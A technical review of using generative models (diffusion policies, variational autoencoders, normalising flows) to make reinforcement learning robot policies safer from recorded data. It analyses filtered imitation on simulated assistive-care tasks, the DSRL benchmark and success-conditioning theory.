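# Generative models as safety constraints on reinforcement learning policies without extra environment interaction

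## Background: safe reinforcement learning, generative models and the count of environment steps

Safe reinforcement learning trains agents by reward while keeping their behaviour within safety limits. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total. This is a problem for a machine that can hurt someone, because the agent learns what is dangerous largely by doing it. Tytarenko (2024), in *Reducing Risk for Assistive Reinforcement Learning Policies with Diffusion Models*, adds that training often takes millions of steps to converge. Good episodes appear much earlier, but the agent keeps disrupting them because it is still exploring.

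Generative models can make use of those early good episodes, or any other record of acceptable behaviour. A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and can produce new samples from it. The techniques used to generate images and text also work on a robot's motor commands. A model trained on recorded safe behaviour learns what a careful agent usually does in each situation, and engineers can use it to constrain a less careful agent to similar actions without further interaction with the environment.

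### The constrained decision problem

When a robot arm feeds a person who cannot lift a spoon, a computer reads the *state* several times a second, which consists of the arm's joint angles, the position of the spoon, and the position and tilt of the person's head. The computer then issues an *action*, a short vector of joint movements. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ because it may give a probability distribution over actions instead of a single one. Each action carried out on the real arm or in the training simulator is one *environment step*, and a run of steps from bowl to mouth is an *episode*. A *reward* $r(s,a)$ scores progress on the task. In the simulated feeding task that Tytarenko used, the robot succeeds when 75% of the food is in the person's mouth, a criterion it can meet even if it bruises the person's lip.

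Safe reinforcement learning therefore records a second number, the *cost* $c(s,a)$, which counts safety violations separately from the reward. For the feeding arm, the cost could be 1 at every step in which the spoon presses on the face harder than an agreed limit, and 0 otherwise. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller definition for tasks with sustained contact, which limits the size of the force, how fast it changes and the impulse it delivers, with special limits for fragile surfaces and no-touch zones.

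A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) combines states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, reward, cost and a cost limit $\kappa$. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa ,$$

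where $\tau$ is an episode produced by the policy and $R(\tau)$ and $C(\tau)$ are its total reward and total cost.

The usual way of solving this turns the limit into a price. A multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ converts cost into lost reward, so the agent maximises $r - \lambda c$, and training adjusts the price as it goes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - \kappa)\bigr).$$

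Here $J_c(\pi)$ is the policy's expected cost and $\alpha$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the expected cost exceeds its limit and falls while it is below the limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under certain conditions, the optimal multiplier recovers the solution of the original problem.

$J_c(\pi)$ is difficult to obtain. An agent that learns online measures it by running its current policy and incurring any violations that result. An *offline* method has only recorded data, so it must estimate $J_c(\pi)$, and Liu and colleagues found this estimation to be the weak point of methods that learn action values. Underestimating the cost nearly removes the penalty and makes the policy unsafe, while overestimating it makes the policy too conservative. The estimates are least reliable for actions missing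 from the data, because there are no recorded outcomes to correct them. A *behaviour prior*, a generative model of which actions are usual in each state, reduces this problem by keeping the policy near actions in the data.

### Average and state-wise safety

The CMDP constraint limits only the average cost, which can permit odd behaviour. Suppose the limit is 1 and the arm can approach quickly, at a cost of 4 per meal, or slowly, at no cost. The quick approach earns more reward, so the best policy uses it at one meal in four, chosen at random. Kushwaha and colleagues note that optimal policies for CMDPs may have to mix actions like this to meet their limits exactly. This would be sensible for a budget of battery charge, but here the person in the chair receives four hard presses at one meal in four, even though the average meets the limit.

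State-wise safety is the stricter demand that no single step break the constraint. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w$ for every transition the policy can produce, and give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. One mistake is irreversible, so a good average is no comfort. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven formulations in common use, from a limit on expected total cost to a limit that must hold at every step with probability 1. An inequality in their survey connects the average with the chance of any violation at all:

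$$\mathbb{P}(\text{at least one unsafe state}) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe states}].$$

If the feeding arm averages 0.05 unsafe states per meal, at most 5% of meals contain one. If it averages 10, which is an ordinary limit on benchmarks, the right-hand side of the inequality is larger than 1, so it doesn't limit the share of meals that contain an unsafe state.

State-wise safety also depends on future states. A spoon moving fast two centimetres from someone's lips has not hurt them yet, but the arm holding it may be unable to stop in time. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call a state *feasible* if some policy can satisfy the constraint at every later step, and *infeasible* if every policy eventually violates it.

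Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that become safe once training has converged from those that also keep every intermediate policy safe. Offline learning trivially removes the danger during training, because no policy acts in the environment while the network learns, but this doesn't guarantee that the finished policy is safe.

### How generative models represent usual actions

The simplest way to use recorded data is *behavioural cloning*, supervised learning that predicts the recorded action from the state. In a simple version, a neural network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian for each state. This fails when two different actions are both good. Suppose a drinking straw on a holder stands between the bowl and the mouth, and half of the recorded carers went around it on the left ($a=-1$) and half on the right ($a=+1$). The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation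 1, so its density is highest at 0, which is a collision with the straw. No carer made that movement, but the Gaussian gives it about 1.6 times the density of either safe path.

A *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE) avoids the average by adding a hidden choice. Its decoder takes the state together with a *latent variable* $z$, a vector of random numbers, and outputs an action; in the same state some values of $z$ decode to the left-hand path and others to the right-hand one. During training a second network, the encoder, reads the state and the recorded action and proposes which values of $z$ could have produced that action. Keswani and colleagues give the objective, which training maximises over the recorded pairs, as

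$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid s,a)}\bigl[\log p(a \mid s,z)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the recorded action. The second is a KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution is from another. It keeps the encoder's distribution over $z$ close to a standard Gaussian $p(z)$. At run time the model has no recorded action to encode, so it draws $z$ from that Gaussian and decodes it in a single pass.

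A *normalising flow* also turns random numbers into actions, but through an invertible function $a = T(u; s)$. Because each action comes from exactly one $u$, the change-of-variables rule gives its probability density, which *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) states for a policy as

$$\pi(a \mid s) = p_u(u)\,\bigl|\det J_T(u; s)\bigr|^{-1},$$

where $p_u$ is the density of the random input and $J_T$ the matrix of derivatives of $T$. The determinant corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes space around $u$. Exact densities are useful for safety, since a flow can score any proposed action for how unusual it is. According to *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Bi-manual Visuomotor Policy* (2025), well-known designs build the function from affine coupling layers, which keep it both invertible and cheap to compute. Researchers disagree about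 how well flows control robots. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, cite poor results in robotic control, whereas Ghugare and Eysenbach (2025), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Continuous Control*, attribute the neglect of flows partly to a mistaken belief that they lack expressive power.

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, set out the mathematics. Training takes a recorded action $a_0$ and blends it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

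$$a_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,a_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\bar\alpha_k$ shrinks as the noise level $k$ rises from 1 to $K$, until almost nothing of the action remains. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy action, the noise level and the state, and learns to guess the noise by minimising $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(a_k, k, s)\|^2$. To generate an action the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps, so that the sample drifts towards the left-hand path or the right-hand one. Some samplers add fresh randomness at every step. Others add none, and then, as Wagenmaker and colleagues point out, the starting noise fixes the action completely.

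Diffusion models are slow to sample from because they need many denoising steps. Keswani and colleagues measured about 18 seconds for 1,000 environment steps of a simulated walking task with a diffusion-based method, against 1.43 seconds with their own CVAE. Diffusion models also make it harder to compute how probable an output is. *Detecting Unsafe Behavior in Neural Network Imitation Policies for Caregiving Robotics* (2024) treats this as a safety problem, because the diffusion policy outputs a short plan of movements without indicating how likely that plan was. Ghugare and Eysenbach list exact likelihoods as available for diffusion models, but only by solving a differential equation.

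All of these models can still produce some actions in the gap between two good ones. A CVAE decoder is a continuous function of $z$, so in the straw example some value of $z$ must decode to the collision at 0. A good fit makes random sampling unlikely to pick such a value but does not rule it out.

The averaging argument also explains less of the success of diffusion policies than many people supposed. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) compared generative policies on common behavioural-cloning benchmarks and found that their advantage came from computing the action in several supervised steps with a suitable amount of randomness, not from representing several alternative actions. A two-step regression policy essentially matched the flow-based ones. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that diffusion policies usually concentrate on one or a few alternatives, even when the demonstrations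 are balanced. It attributes this to the random pairing of actions with noise samples in training, which blurs the difference between the alternatives. If a feeding robot needs only one safe path, a policy that always takes the left-hand one does no harm. But the loss of the right-hand path matters when the model is used to judge whether movements are normal, because it will rate a safe movement along that path as abnormal.

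### Where the model can act

A generative model can enter the feeding robot's control at five places. The most drastic option is to replace the policy with the model. Tytarenko collects episodes from a half-trained policy and fits a diffusion model to the successful ones, which is a form of *filtered imitation*. The generative model can also supply the policy's action space. The policy then picks a latent variable, which the frozen model decodes into a movement, instead of commanding the joints directly. Wagenmaker and colleagues use a frozen diffusion policy in this way, treating it as though it were part of the environment.

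A designer can also let the policy choose actions directly and use the model to regularise its training. Training then either penalises departures from recorded behaviour or caps them. Keswani and colleagues write the cap as $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \varepsilon$, where $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that produced the records. The model can also edit individual actions after training. Yoneda and colleagues partially corrupt a human operator's command with noise and use a diffusion model to remove the noise, which pulls the command towards the demonstrations while preserving some of the operator's intent.

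Generative models can also predict the consequences of actions. A *world model*, trained on recorded actions and what followed them, forecasts where a proposed action would lead. If the predicted outcome is unsafe, a *shield*, a module that checks actions at run time, blocks or replaces the action.

A generative model of actions estimates only how common an action is in its training data, and common actions are only as safe as the behaviour recorded there. To separate harmful actions from merely rare ones, designers often add a *safety critic*, a learned estimate of the harm an action will lead to later.

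### What "without extra interaction" can mean

Tytarenko describes the method as making risky policies safer "without additional environmental interactions". Such a claim can refer to any of three counts of environment steps: those used to train the policy, those used to produce the safe data, and those used to fit or apply the constraint. Only the third count is zero by definition. Fitting uses stored data, and although the constraint is applied while the robot moves, the robot would have taken those steps for its work anyway.

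In Tytarenko's feeding task, the policy was trained for 400,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard online algorithm. The data consisted of 1,000 successful episodes. The PPO policy succeeded 33% of the time, so collecting these episodes after training would take roughly 3,000 attempts. In a simulated bed-bathing task, PPO succeeded only 2% of the time after two million steps, so 1,000 successes would take about 50,000 attempts. Unless those attempts averaged 40 steps or fewer, collecting the data would take more environment steps than training the policy. Tytarenko notes that the successful episodes can instead be saved during training, so the same steps serve both purposes, but those steps are still needed.

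Human demonstrations are cheaper and less risky to collect, because a person is in control while the robot moves. *Detecting Unsafe Behavior in Neural Network Imitation Policies for Caregiving Robotics* states that some diffusion policies need up to 200 or 300 demonstrations.

Training a policy with a frozen generative model can still require environment steps. In the online form of Wagenmaker and colleagues' diffusion steering, the demonstrations and the diffusion model are fixed in advance, but the small policy that chooses the noise still learns by acting. *OGPO* (2026) describes it as training on transitions collected by executing the decoded actions in the environment. Wagenmaker and colleagues report cases in which success rose from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 episodes. They also ran the method on recorded data alone.

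For comparison, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) trains policies online for a million environment steps on each of two simulated running tasks. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a cost limit of 25. A policy that exactly reached the limit in every episode would take 25,000 unsafe steps during training on each task, with no consequence in a simulator beyond the computing time used.

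Testing adds environment steps that none of the three counts include. An offline method can be completed without any new steps, so the first trial with a person is also the first evidence that the constraint holds.

### The DSRL benchmark

Most measurements of offline safe reinforcement learning come from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues released in 2023. It contains more than 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 simulated tasks in three families, and each transition is labelled with its reward and cost.

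| Family | Tasks | Recorded episodes | Original cost limits | Stricter limit in later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium: small robots reach goals, press buttons, push objects or circle; walking and swimming robots obey a speed limit | 21 | 51,709 | 20, 40, 80 | 10 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym: balls, cars, drones and four-legged "ants" run or circle | 8 | 14,498 | 10, 20, 40 | 5 |
| MetaDrive: a car drives through traffic | 9 | 9,000 | 10, 20, 40 | 5 |

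Producing the DSRL dataset also required environment interaction. Liu and colleagues trained safe-reinforcement-learning algorithms online under many different cost limits, then thinned out near-duplicate episodes. Training a policy on DSRL takes no further environment steps, but it relies on all the steps taken to produce the dataset.

Two numbers score each policy:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C_\pi}{\kappa}.$$

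$R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's average reward and cost per episode, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest episode rewards observed for the task. Liu and colleagues multiply the return by 100 in their formula but report fractions in their tables, and they add a tiny constant to the cost ratio to avoid dividing by zero when the cost limit is zero. A normalised cost of 1 or less counts as safe. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit, behavioural cloning on all the data has a normalised return of 0.97 and a normalised cost of 13.1, so its reward is close to the highest observed but its cost is about thirteen times the limit.

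In the original protocol, each score is an average over three cost limits, three training runs with different random seeds and 20 test episodes. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the same limits. Averaging over limits can hide a failure. A policy with a cost of 30 per episode scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 against limits of 20, 40 and 80. The mean is 0.875, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the tightest limit by 50%. Keswani and colleagues use the single stricter limits. If a policy's behaviour does not depend on the limit, this change alone multiplies its normalised cost by about 3.4, so scores from the two protocols are not comparable. For example, behavioural cloning on one of the button-pressing tasks scores 1.38 in the tables of Liu and colleagues and 6.19 in those of Keswani and colleagues.

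The benchmark measures average safety under either protocol. Keswani and colleagues, whose method deals with single states, say that their DSRL results do not demonstrate state-wise safety. None of the 38 tasks involves a robot touching a person.

Wagenmaker and colleagues also use the abbreviation DSRL for their method, diffusion steering via reinforcement learning. Their algorithm improves a robot's reward and has no cost limit, so "DSRL results" in a paper on diffusion policies may have nothing to do with safety.

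## Training a generative model on the successful or safe episodes only

Filtered imitation trains a new policy to copy the recorded episodes that ended well and discards the rest. Tytarenko tested it on four care tasks with a simulated Jaco robot arm, using the following procedure:

1. Train a PPO policy for a fixed number of environment steps and stop well before it converges.
2. Run the half-trained policy and record the episodes.
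3. Score each episode 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, and keep 1,000 successes per task.
4. Train a diffusion policy on the successes.

The diffusion policy is a transformer network that reads a short window of states and outputs a short sequence of actions. Another common architecture, the U-Net, gave almost the same results. On many tasks, performance fell with fewer than 300 successful episodes.

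The diffusion policy starts from freshly initialised weights, and PPO contributes only the recorded episodes, so Tytarenko's label "fine-tuned" does not mean an adjusted PPO policy. The diffusion policy then replaces PPO rather than supervising it or vetoing its actions. Nothing supervises the diffusion policy either, so if it outputs a movement unlike anything in the 1,000 episodes, the arm carries it out.

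| Task | What counts as success | PPO | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 75% of the food is in the person's mouth | 33% | 86% |
| Drinking | 75% of the water is in the person's mouth | 10% | 56% |
| Arm manipulation | the person's arm is in its new position | 19% | 71% |
| Bed bathing | the sponge has touched the necessary spots | 2% | 12% |

The method also helped when the original policy was fully trained. PPO succeeded at feeding 87% of the time, and a diffusion policy trained on its successful episodes reached 98%.

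These results are hard to weigh because Tytarenko gives a single figure per task, without error bars, repeated training runs or the number of test episodes. Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019) introduced the simulator in *Assistive Gym*. They trained each policy from three random seeds and tested the best one on 100 episodes. If Tytarenko also used 100 test episodes per policy, the rise from 87% to 98% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 18 points. Chance in testing would then be unlikely to explain the gain, but differences between training runs could still account for some of it.

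The experiments also lack a simpler imitation baseline, such as a plain regression network trained on the same 1,000 episodes, to test whether diffusion matters. Training a diffusion policy on all the episodes would show the effect of filtering.

The largest omission is harm, because Tytarenko equates reducing risk with improving the success rate. The drop in feeding "risk" from 67% to 14% is therefore a drop in failures and doesn't measure whether the robot hurt the person. In arm manipulation, Erickson and colleagues found that PPO often lifted the person's arm with the thin edge of the tool, which put high pressure on the person. The simulator's standard reward subtracts points for high pressure, for forces above 10 newtons near the target and for spilled food. Tytarenko's filter uses only the success score, so it would keep a feeding episode that succeeded but hurt the person, and discard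 one that failed only because food was left on the spoon.

### Counting the environment steps

Collecting the 1,000 successes takes environment steps, but fitting the diffusion policy to them takes no more. Erickson and colleagues ran episodes of 200 steps, or 20 seconds at ten actions per second. Tytarenko ended episodes on success, so the table gives a range for each task, from the total if successes took no steps to the total if they took all 200.

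| Task | PPO training steps | Episodes needed for 1,000 successes | Steps in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 400,000 | 3,000 | 410,000 to 610,000 |
| Drinking | 1 million | 10,000 | 1.8 to 2.0 million |
| Arm manipulation | 1 million | 5,300 | 0.85 to 1.05 million |
| Bed bathing | 2 million | 50,000 | 9.8 to 10 million |

Collecting the data separately therefore takes about as much environment interaction as training for arm manipulation, twice as much for drinking and five times as much for bed bathing. The feeding figure is less certain because Tytarenko's definition of success mentions a ten-second limit. If episodes ended at that limit, the feeding figure would halve.

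Saving the successes during PPO training would avoid this problem, but some tasks would not produce enough of them. Two million steps contain about 10,000 full-length bathing episodes, which at a 2% success rate yield 200 successes, below the 300 at which performance began to suffer. A million steps of drinking at a 10% success rate yield 500 to 560. Both figures are overestimates because they are calculated as if PPO succeeded as often at the start of training as at the end.

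The saving over ordinary training is also smaller than it looks. Tytarenko reports that PPO, trained to convergence over up to several million steps, usually matches the diffusion policy. The drinking task needs about three million steps if its data are collected separately, so the two approaches may need about the same number of steps. The bed bathing task takes about 12 million steps in total, for 12% success. Erickson and colleagues trained their PPO policies for 10 million steps, and the policy for the best-performing robot reached 24%. The robots and the rules for ending episodes differed, so the comparison is rough.

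### Why lucky risks survive the filter

Suppose that a policy $\pi_0$ produced the recorded episodes. A model that copies the successful ones perfectly learns how likely each action was, given that the episode later succeeded. By Bayes' rule this is

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = P(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} .$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the probability that the old policy eventually succeeds after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is its average probability of success from that state. The formula makes an action more likely if it succeeds more often than average and less likely if it succeeds less often. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses this formula in detail. Tytarenko's diffusion policy has the same target.

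The formula multiplies the old probabilities instead of replacing them, so popular risks survive. Suppose the feeding arm can either move straight in, which works only if the person keeps still, or wait for the person to settle. Moving straight in succeeds 50% of the time and the old policy does it 80% of the time. Waiting succeeds 90% of the time, but the policy does it only 20% of the time. In 100 meals there are 40 risky successes and 18 careful ones, for a success rate of 58%. The filter keeps those 58 meals, and a perfect copy moves straight in at $40/58 = 69\%$ of meals. Its success rate is

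$$0.69 \times 0.5 + 0.31 \times 0.9 \approx 0.62 .$$

The new policy still fails at 38% of meals, even though filtering removed every failure from the data. In the 40 risky successes, the person happened to keep still. The model can copy the arm's movement from those meals, but the same movement can fail if the next person moves.

Russo proves that the size of the gain depends on how much the success rate varies between actions:

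$$\frac{V_{+}(s) - V(s)}{V(s)} \ \ge\ \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{mean of } Q(s,a)}\right)^{2},$$

where $V_+$ is the new policy's probability of success and the mean and standard deviation are over the old policy's actions. For a single decision the two sides are equal. In the feeding example the standard deviation is 0.16 and the mean 0.58, so the relative gain is 7.6%, which takes 58% to 62.4%. If every action succeeds equally often, or if the old policy always does the same thing, filtering changes nothing.

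Because the right-hand side is never negative, a perfect copy can't succeed less often than the original. A trained network is only an approximate copy, trained on states from successful episodes, and when it runs it also reaches the unlucky states that the filter removed. Russo bounds the resulting loss by $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the network's excess error on the successful episodes and $M$ is the largest ratio between how often a state occurs in those episodes and how often the copied policy visits it. When actions have fully predictable results, $M=1$.

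### Filtering again and again

If one round of filtering helps a little, a designer can run the new policy, filter its episodes and train again. For a single decision, Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, give the success rate after $k$ rounds as

$$V_k = \frac{\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,q_a^{\,k+1}}{\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,q_a^{\,k}} ,$$

where $q_a$ is the success rate of action $a$. In the feeding example this produces the following sequence:

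| Rounds of filtering | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58% | 62% | 68% | 74% | 83% | 89.6% |

The sequence approaches 90%, the success rate of the careful action. Brun and Sun prove that, for a broad class of problems, repeated filtering converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. So if the half-trained arm never waits for the person to settle, it won't learn to wait through more rounds of filtering.

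Each round also needs episodes from the latest policy. In the feeding example, collecting 1,000 successes in each of five rounds takes about 7,400 meals, 5,700 of them after the first round. Repeated filtering therefore gives up the advantage of working from stored data.

With small batches, the policy can also lose good actions by chance. Suppose a careful action succeeds 90% of the time but the policy chooses it only 2% of the time. The chance that a batch of 20 episodes contains no success with that action is $0.982^{20} \approx 70\%$, and the action then almost disappears from the next policy. This might help explain why success rose at first and then levelled off in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), which ran 20 rounds of 20 episodes and also kept the original expert demonstrations in every round.

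*Reverse to Advance* (2026) had better results. It starts from demonstrations of an easy task played backwards, then improves the policy using the policy's own episodes. Over six rounds, the average success rate on four simulated tasks rose from 33.1% to 96.3%. On four real manipulation tasks, it rose from 40% to 70% between the first and fourth rounds.

### Why Tytarenko's gains are so much larger

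A single round took Tytarenko's feeding policy from 33% to 86%, while the worked example gained four points. The most likely reason is that the simulator leaves little to luck once an episode has begun. When an action has only one possible result, $Q(s_t,a_t)$ equals $V(s_{t+1})$, and the probability that the copied policy chooses a whole sequence of actions simplifies to

$$\prod_t \pi_+(a_t \mid s_t) = \prod_t \pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)\,\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{V(s_t)} = \frac{V(s_{\text{end}})}{V(s_1)} \prod_t \pi_0(a_t \mid s_t).$$

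$V(s_{\text{end}})$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so every failing sequence gets probability zero. A model that perfectly copied the remaining sequences would succeed every time from any starting position where the old policy sometimes succeeded. PPO's failures would then come from variation in its own actions, which filtering can remove.

Assistive Gym is close to this case. Erickson and colleagues vary the person's head orientation or resting position and the arm's starting position, but in their standard setting the person then tries to hold still. Even the simulated tremor is an offset of fixed size that changes sign at every step. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in theory, random starting positions do no harm as long as what follows is nearly predictable. A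 real person may cough or turn away halfway through, which reintroduces the luck in the worked example. Gains in this simulator may therefore overstate what filtering would achieve with people.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show why low success rates are a problem. Their bound on the shortfall in expected return is

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2 ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chance that a step does not go as predicted, $\alpha$ is the smallest share of recorded episodes, from any starting state, that achieve the desired outcome, and $H$ is the number of steps. The factor $H^2$ makes the bound far too loose to predict success over 200 steps. But if the overall success rates stand in for $\alpha$, the same amount of randomness counts about ten times as much for bed bathing at 2% as for feeding at 33%. When success is rare, a larger share of the successes may be flukes.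 Tytarenko offers a different explanation for the weak bathing result, that the successful episodes were too similar to cover the task.

Removing exploration noise could also account for much of the gain. PPO normally draws each action at random from a distribution, and Tytarenko suggests that this exploration kept it from settling on successful movements. Always taking the centre of the distribution would remove the noise without a new model, but Tytarenko does not report a comparison with this method.

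The diffusion policy also plans several actions at once and reads several past states. Russo suggests that choosing actions in blocks may make success vary more between choices, which would increase the gain from filtering. Long episodes also magnify relative gains. If a meal required ten independent choices like the one in the worked example, and all of them had to go well, one round of filtering would roughly double the success rate, from 0.43% to 0.90%. Repetition alone therefore cannot explain a figure like 86%.

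*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reports a negative result that fits this account. The study used a vision-language-action model, a large robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, to move a chess king between two named squares. Kripner and Straka collected 1,000 simulated episodes from a policy with a 32% success rate and retrained the model on its original demonstrations plus the successful episodes. They then repeated this with 10,000 episodes from a policy with a 60% success rate. Neither retrained model improved by more than the noise, about three percentage points with 1,000 test episodes per model.

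Their starting policies had learned from demonstrations instead of trial and error, and varied less than the demonstrations did. By Russo's formula, a policy with little variation gains little from filtering. The original demonstrations also stayed in the training set and diluted the effect of the new episodes.

### Keeping only the safe episodes

A designer can filter episodes by cost instead of success. The DSRL benchmark includes a baseline called BC-Safe, which applies behavioural cloning only to episodes whose total cost is within the limit. Liu and colleagues compare it with BC-All, which trains on every episode and so provides the unfiltered control that Tytarenko's experiment lacks.

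| Task family | BC-All reward | BC-All cost | BC-Safe reward | BC-Safe cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.57 | 3.35 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| MetaDrive | 0.49 | 2.09 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The figures are normalised, so a cost above 1 is over the limit. Of the 23 tasks and task groups in the main results, BC-All is safe on 6 and BC-Safe on 19. This is strong evidence that filtering improves average safety without a diffusion model or an estimate of future cost.

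The loss of reward varies greatly between tasks. On HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, filtering cut the cost from 13.1 to 0.54 while the reward fell from 0.97 to 0.88. On one of the tasks where a small robot must reach a goal among hazards, the cost fell from 1.97 to 0.78, but the reward almost halved, from 0.54 to 0.29. On the hardest driving tasks with sparse traffic, filtering raised the cost from 1.80 to 3.25. A model trained only on safe drives may not learn how to recover from a mistake, although Liu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

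A "safe" episode can still contain violations. If the limit is 20 violations per episode, an episode with 19 passes the filter, and the policy learns to copy those violations. To use a stricter limit, a designer has to filter the data and train again.

*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, by Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, proves that if a designer removes every episode whose cost exceeds the limit, a policy that produced exactly the remaining episodes, in their original proportions, would satisfy the cost constraint. This holds because the average of costs within the limit is also within the limit. But Hoang and colleagues point out that such a policy may not exist, because the environment's dynamics can make it impossible to avoid all the bad episodes while keeping the good ones. In the feeding example, no policy can move straight in only when the person is about to keep still.

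A model can also train on all the episodes if it takes the outcome as an input. Its training data then includes each episode's total reward and cost along with the states, and at run time the designer requests a high reward and a low cost. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the resulting policy, for a requested reward $R$, as the old policy multiplied by $f(R \mid s,a)/f(R \mid s)$, where $f$ is the probability density of the total reward. This is the success formula with an exact total in place of a yes-or-no outcome, so the policy can still copy risky actions that turned out well by luck.

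Liu and colleagues tested a model of this type, the Constrained Decision Transformer. It earned more reward than BC-Safe in all three families, with average costs of 1.01, 1.08 and 0.59, the first two just over the limit. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that such models generally cannot join the good beginning of one episode to the good ending of another. Filtering has a similar weakness because it discards the good beginning of an episode that goes wrong only at the very end.

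Stricter filters can catch harm that a success score misses. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) discards failures, unusually long episodes and successes in which an object moved without the robot touching it. A feeding robot's filter could also discard meals that involved excessive force. But if only half of Tytarenko's successful meals passed such a test, collecting 1,000 examples would take about 6,000 attempts instead of 3,000.

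A stricter filter can also favour risky actions if it keeps only exceptional results. Russo gives an example with 100 actions. One reliably scores about 0.9 out of 1, and the other 99 average 0.5 but swing between very low and very high scores. A moderately high threshold favours the reliable action, but an extreme one favours the erratic actions because they reach the very highest scores more often, and the copied policy becomes worse than the original. Similarly, a filter that kept only the fastest meals could favour an arm that rushes.

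### Distilling reinforcement learning into larger robot policies

Researchers now train large generative robot policies on recorded reinforcement learning episodes, often to avoid the cost of human demonstrations. *RLDG* (2024) trains a separate policy on each task by reinforcement learning, then trains a general robot model on the policies' episodes. The general model outperformed one trained on human demonstrations and handled new situations better than the specialised policies. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) freezes the general model and trains small networks to correct its actions, then trains the model on the corrected episodes. Training on this data could also work better than training on demonstrations from human operators alone.

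*Beyond Policy Patches* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined what a model learns by copying successes. The general model used flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. It never inserted a peg with two robot arms on its own, but when a small specialist trained by reinforcement learning took over the most precise phase, all 30 trials succeeded. The researchers then trained the general model on 10 successful episodes in which the specialist had helped. After this training, the general model succeeded in only 18 of 30 trials without the specialist.

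The copy also learned the specialist's jitter, which would matter on an arm holding a spoon near someone's face. Mean jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 11.1 m/s³ for the copy and 10.3 m/s³ for the specialist. Every training episode was a success, so filtering for success could not remove the jitter.

Jiang and colleagues got better results by asking the specialist again. For each recorded state in the precise phase, they drew eight possible actions from the specialist and scored them with its critic, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to success. The general model then learned from all eight, with weights

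$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\hat A_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\hat A_j/\tau)},$$

where $\hat A_i$ is the critic's score relative to the other candidates and $\tau$ sets how strongly the best ones dominate. With equal weights, success rose to 77%. With the critic's weights it reached 90%, and jerk fell to 6.7 m/s³. This needed no further robot episodes, but it did need the specialist and its critic as well as the recordings. With only 30 trials per version, the smaller differences are uncertain.

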